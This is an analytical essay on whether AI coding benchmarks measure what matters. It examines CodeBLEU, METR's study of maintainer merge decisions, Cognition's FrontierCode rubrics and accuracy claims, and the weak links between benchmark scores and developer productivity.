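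Exam boards check whether each question is harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils in another, and drop the questions that are. The same check works for families of AI models if enough models have taken the test and most tasks are equally hard for equally able models from different families. If half the tasks favour one family and half favour the other, the data can't show which half is fair.

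Comparisons between people and AI models are harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds human results to Epoch AI's index and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. No single difficulty value can describe such a benchmark for both groups, so they can't be meaningfully compared on one scale. The post's reasonable fix is to extend the index to four skills, but the index then gives a score for each skill instead of one overall number.

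### Why estimated weights don't settle what should count

A task with a steep slope is a good measure of whatever the benchmark's tasks have in common. The designers' choice of tasks determines whether that is the ability a reader cares about. If 90 of 100 tasks are Python bug fixes and the other ten are on system design, the estimated ability will be mostly skill at fixing Python bugs, and the system design tasks may get low weights because they require a different skill.

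Fitting a statistical model can't ensure what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which requires tasks that cover every important part of the construct. Suppose one task checks whether an agent can migrate a database without losing records, and success on it is unrelated to success on the other tasks. Its slope will be near zero, so failing it will hardly affect an agent's score, even though a bank might reasonably refuse to use any agent that fails. If every agent passes, the task doesn't separate them and gets no useful slope, but the bank would still want to keep it in case the next agent fails.

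How tasks are divided into benchmarks also affects the weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in their index. With four equally informative benchmarks, splitting one would raise its share of the total weight from 25% to 40%, even though no model's answers changed.

They suggest that users choose the benchmarks they trust or give more weight to those that matter for their purpose. This is sensible, but it brings back the hand-set weights that the method was supposed to replace. A company that cares mainly about security still has to decide how many security tasks to include and how much weight to give them.

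## Compare the score with outcomes outside the benchmark

Researchers can use statistics to find what a benchmark's tasks have in common, but only evidence from outside the benchmark can show that this shared element matters. They get this evidence by comparing scores with a criterion, an outcome that the score should predict. People have a reason to use the score if, for example, maintainers merge patches from higher-scoring models more often, or code from those models breaks less often after release.

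### No outcome is a perfect criterion

Merge decisions are a natural choice because the people who make them have to maintain the code, but the decisions also depend on those people's taste and workload. Review time is easy to record, but a reviewer can save time by checking less carefully. Later defects are closer to what users care about, but somebody has to find and report them. Suppose model A's code has 10 defects and model B's has 20. If A's code runs in a popular app whose users find 90% of the defects, and B's runs in an obscure tool whose users find 30%, the records will show nine defects for A and six for B.

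An employer probably cares most about maintenance cost and developer productivity, which are also the hardest outcomes to attribute to a model. The cost of a change depends on who makes it and what the customer asked for. Productivity depends on a developer's experience and how much of the working day they spend programming. Maintenance costs can take years to appear, and by then most teams will have switched to a newer model.

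Random noise in a criterion makes a good score look worse than it is. If the score has a reliability of R₁ and the criterion has a reliability of R₂, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between them shrinks to 0.54. Bias can be worse because it can also make a bad score look good. For example, maintainers who know which model wrote each patch may go easier on models with a strong reputation. If that reputation comes from the benchmark, the benchmark will seem to predict their decisions.

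### CodeBLEU and the trouble with few models

An early attempt to check a coding composite against people's opinions dates from 2020, when Shuo Ren and colleagues introduced CodeBLEU. Researchers often graded generated code with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. BLEU treats code as ordinary text, so CodeBLEU adds three more components:

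α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match.

Weighted BLEU gives extra weight to the language's keywords, such as "return". The syntax match compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the data-flow match compares how values pass between variables.

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on writing code from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs, and had people rate the results. With equal weights, CodeBLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979 on the three tasks, compared with 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923 for plain BLEU. They then tried other weights and recommended 0.4 each for syntax and data flow and 0.1 each for the other two components, because the correlations improved when syntax and data flow counted for more. The weights in Zibaeirad's patch-repair formula, which includes CodeBLEU, are supposedly empirical too,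 but only Ren and colleagues reported which outcome they used to judge the weights and which alternatives they tried.

The weakness is that each correlation covers only three or four systems. The usual way to find the uncertainty of a correlation r over n systems is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and then convert the ends of the interval back. For a correlation of 0.977 over four systems, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to almost 1. With three systems, the standard error is infinite. These data can't show that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU, let alone that 0.4 is a better weight than 0.25.

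Mikhail Evtikhiev and colleagues later compared six automatic measures, including CodeBLEU, with human ratings. On a set of Python one-liners, none of the measures could identify the better of two models with 95% certainty if their scores were less than five points apart. On classes for cards in the video game Hearthstone, which all have a similar structure, a gap of two points was enough. They recommended ChrF, which compares only short sequences of characters, over CodeBLEU, which combines four components using tuned weights.

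A correlation also depends on which models a study includes. People who consult a leaderboard mostly compare the best models, whose scores are close together, and correlations are weaker over a narrow range. Psychometricians call this range restriction. Let r be the correlation across all models, and let u be the spread of the selected models' scores as a share of the full spread. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation among the selected models is

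r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²).

A correlation of 0.8 across all models falls to 0.55 among models with half the spread in scores, and to 0.37 among models with 30% of it. The score predicts the outcome as accurately as before, but the outcomes vary less. Conversely, adding enough old, weak models to double the spread can raise a correlation from 0.3 to 0.53 without making the score any better at separating the models people choose between.

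### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

The strongest study of merge decisions is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or send back. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

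The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written a patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It told them that the patches had passed automated tests. Because nobody had instructed the agents to write tests, it also asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the AI patches.

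After adjustment for the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human patches, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than their merge scores (standard error 2.7). Without this adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, slightly more than half the rate for human patches.

METR's headline figure, that roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests would not be merged, already adjusts for how strictly the maintainers judge human patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* overstates the result when it reports that these patches "would never get merged". The maintainers could only accept a patch or request changes, and the agents had no chance to make those changes. METR thinks feedback or better prompting could solve many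 of the problems.

The human baseline of 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, depending on the true baseline. Tests would still be more lenient than maintainers throughout that range.

Differences between projects add to the uncertainty. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed for pytest, so its larger gap could reflect either the project's high standards or that reviewer's.

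METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check on 31 failed patches supports this, since valid work had failed the tests on only one of 27 issues. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of tasks that models often fail found faulty tests in most of them. When METR corrected for wrongly rejected patches at the rate it had observed, the results were similar.

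For a leaderboard, the order of the models matters more than the gap. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The table compares these time horizons with the number of passing patches.

| Model | Passing patches | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
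| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both sets of time horizons, but GPT-5 drops from second place in the test-based set to a tie for last in the other. The rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.46. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which tests don't measure. However, five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and METR had to extrapolate some of the horizons because SWE-bench Verified covers such a narrow range of task lengths. METR trusts only the general result that tests greatly overstate the horizons.

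The evidence on progress over time is also weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). All five models are long outdated, so the study is better evidence about what tests miss than about how often maintainers would reject a current model's work.

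### How Cognition built FrontierCode

METR brought in maintainers after the agents had finished, whereas for FrontierCode maintainers write down their standards in advance so that software can apply them to any number of patches. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects on the first version, published in June 2026. More than 20 developers created 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

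An agent receives a short task description and the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Besides ordinary tests and an LLM judge, the grading includes some less common checks:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code. A test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect the bug.
- Limits on changed files and lines penalise an agent that rewrites unrelated code.
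- A language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names and error messages in the agent's solution.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the problem that the last check addresses. Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. Adapting the tests can prevent this, but if a language model makes them too lenient, they could accept a wrong solution.

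Each task's author also tested the rubric with a bad solution designed to cheat it and a valid alternative that should pass. The author then wrote four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. This is far more checking than most benchmarks get, and it should catch many of the faults that make test results unreliable.

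The subset of tasks matters a lot when comparing published scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the first version, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies a score of about 87% on the easiest 50.

Version 2.0, from October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and adds security patches and performance improvements. According to Cognition, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The rubrics also put more emphasis on thoroughness. If the task description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. The table gives Cognition's results at launch for eight models on both versions.

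| Model | Score on 2.0 (%) | Score on 1.1 (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, with the gap between first and last place growing from about 11 points to 28. The correlation between the two sets of scores depends strongly on which models are included. It is 0.94 across all eight, 0.73 without the top two, and −0.42 among the four models in places three to six.

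Each model appears at whichever reasoning effort gave it the best score. This slightly favours models with more settings, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. If a model's settings are all equally good, its best result will on average be 1.2 standard errors too high with five settings and about 0.8 too high with three.

### The maker's interest and the 81% claim

Cognition sells the coding agent Devin and develops its own coding models, so it has an interest in the FrontierCode results. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's latest model, SWE-2, by citing its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a percentage point below Claude Fable 5.1, at a 64% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench 4, which other developers created, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

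There is also evidence against a bias towards SWE-2. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth in FrontierCode 2.0, and Cognition published the result. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. The extra training seems to have improved the model generally, not just on FrontierCode's tasks.

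Cognition sensibly keeps the tasks private to prevent them from leaking into training data, but this also stops most outsiders from examining the rubrics. Epoch AI copies its FrontierCode results from Cognition's leaderboard, so publishing them again adds little reassurance. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks itself, which checks the scores but not whether the rubrics are right.

The launch post's accuracy claim needs more care, because Lu and colleagues word it in two ways. Near the top, they write that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, they write that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Misclassifications also include false negatives, which are correct solutions that it rejects.

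A large cut in false positives can produce a much smaller cut in total errors. Suppose a benchmark grades 100 wrong and 100 correct solutions, accepting 20 of the wrong ones and rejecting 20 of the correct ones. A stricter benchmark could cut the false positives by 81%, to about 4, while its false negatives rise to 30. Total errors would then fall by only 15%, from 40 to 34. This difference matters for FrontierCode because any of its many blocking criteria can reject a good solution.

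The two versions of the claim also make different comparisons, one with SWE-Bench Pro and the other with leading benchmarks in general. An independent judge disagreed with SWE-Bench Pro's tests 32.4% of the time. Cutting that rate by 81% would leave 6.2%, which is more than DeepSWE's 1.4%. Cognition and the judge used different methods, so this doesn't prove that DeepSWE has the better grader, but it is a reason to trust the comparison with SWE-Bench Pro more than the general one.

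Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available. Even if errors did fall by 81%, that drop wouldn't prove their conclusion, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks, the weights, and whether the remaining errors affect all models equally.

### Do the rubrics predict real merge decisions?

Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets their criteria. This prediction is testable, but the launch post reports no comparison between rubric results and real merge decisions. The evidence is that maintainers wrote the rubrics and tested them on solutions they had written for the purpose, which in Messick's terms is evidence about content rather than about a criterion.

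A maintainer who writes a rubric can easily forget a requirement or include one that he wouldn't enforce in practice. This can happen with the thoroughness criteria, because some maintainers would refuse a patch that fixes a bug in only one of two places, while others would merge it and open a new issue for the other.

Real merge decisions wouldn't be a perfect standard either. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Some of these solutions probably differ because the task differs from the original request, but Cognition's reviewers also repeatedly found unhandled edge cases in the merged code. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A rubric that rejects such code sets a better standard than the decision to merge it, but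 it then measures what maintainers would want after 40 hours of thought rather than what they would normally merge.

Cognition could measure how much its rubrics' verdicts differ from maintainers' decisions by copying METR's design. Maintainers who had no part in writing a task's rubric would review AI patches for that task without knowing the rubric's verdict, along with some human patches as a baseline. If they accepted 85% of 200 passing patches, the 95% confidence interval would run from 80% to 90%. They would also have to review some failing patches, because they could accept most of the few patches a rubric passes even if it rejects most acceptable work.

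### A composite checked against reviewers' time

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) has the kind of evidence that FrontierCode lacks. The paper's Human-Centric Composite Score combines readability, adherence to a developer's style and ease of review. Its benchmark, PairEval, contains 1,800 coding tasks, profiles of developers' preferred styles, and review annotations from 120 developers.

In a human study, reviewers took 28% less time to review code optimised for the composite, and their defect detection rate was 15 percentage points higher. The two results are more convincing together, because reviewers who saved time by checking less carefully should have found fewer defects.

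The experiment also answers Cronbach and Meehl's question of whether coaching for a test improves anything besides the test score. The researchers deliberately raised the score, and real reviews improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models, because models differ in many other ways.

It doesn't validate the whole formula, though. Ease of review is one of the three components, so it isn't surprising that optimising for the composite makes reviews easier. The improvement might come entirely from that component. To find out, researchers could optimise code for one component at a time and measure review time for each version.

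Across six model families, the composite correlates with pass@1 at 0.92. The data can't show that correctness and usefulness to people are distinct, although *Beyond Pass@k* treats the correlation as confirmation that they are related but distinct. With only six families, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.99 (Fisher z = 1.589, standard error = 1/√3 = 0.577). The composite would contain a lot of information that pass@1 lacks if the true correlation were near 0.43, but it would be almost the same measurement if the correlation were near 0.99.

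The reported p < 0.05 rules out only a correlation of zero, and with six models any correlation above 0.81 would reach that threshold. Noise could explain why the correlation isn't higher. If both scores had a reliability of 0.92, two perfectly correlated abilities would produce the observed correlation of 0.92. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score but not the highest pass@1, though a single swap in rank between strong models can also happen by chance.

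Training can raise the composite without raising pass@1, which is a better sign that the two scores measure different things. Fine-tuning a model on pairs of better and worse code, as measured by the composite, raised the composite by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by only 0.01. If both scores depended on a single ability, pass@1 should have risen too when the composite rose that much.

Small studies can still show what a composite leaves out. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, gave three models the same sequence of 14 prompts for a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA. They tested the intermediate results, used software to measure code quality, and had volunteer developers review the code. The reviewers identified problems that tests alone would have missed, especially with the code's readiness for production. But with only three models, two unrelated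 measures have a one in six chance of producing the same ranking, so the study can suggest a new component but can't determine its weight.

### Benchmark scores and productivity

Hardly any research connects benchmark scores with how much developers get done. In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (January 2025), Reiter wrote that he knew of no data on whether models that do well on SWE-bench also do well in real projects. He contrasted the benchmark with a 2024 study in which 26 engineers used GitHub Copilot in their normal work and kept detailed logs. They saved about a third of their time on the tasks where they used it, and saved more on repetitive tasks than on complex ones. Reiter suspects the figure is too high, because people may work harder when they know researchers are watching.

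That study covers one product, so it can't show whether a model with a higher benchmark score saves more time. It also leaves out requirements, design and coordination, which take up much of a developer's time. If programming takes 40% of the working week and a model cuts that time by a third, the week's work shrinks by only about 13%.

METR found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. The result surprised METR and other experts, because the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now finds the slowdown slightly less surprising, because a patch can pass the tests and still not be acceptable to maintainers. This explanation is plausible, since a developer who has to repair such a patch may lose the time it saved. But a slowdown with one generation of tools doesn't show how productivity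 changes as scores rise.

To measure that relationship, researchers would have to assign several models at random to developers' tasks, which would require many tasks because task times vary so much. If the logarithm of the time per task has a standard deviation of 0.8, a study would need about 920 tasks with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model makes developers 10% faster than another. A comparison of ten models would take over 9,000 tasks, and newer models would probably replace most of the ten before the study ended.

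Testing models on a smaller number of real tasks takes fewer resources. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index. The tasks come from one employer and aren't specifically about coding, but the results show that a model can lead an index and still not be good enough for a particular job.

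A standard that all six models fail can't show whether the index ranks them correctly, because an outcome that is the same for every model can't correlate with their scores. A graded outcome, such as the minutes an employee needs to correct each result, could show whether models with higher scores leave less work to do.
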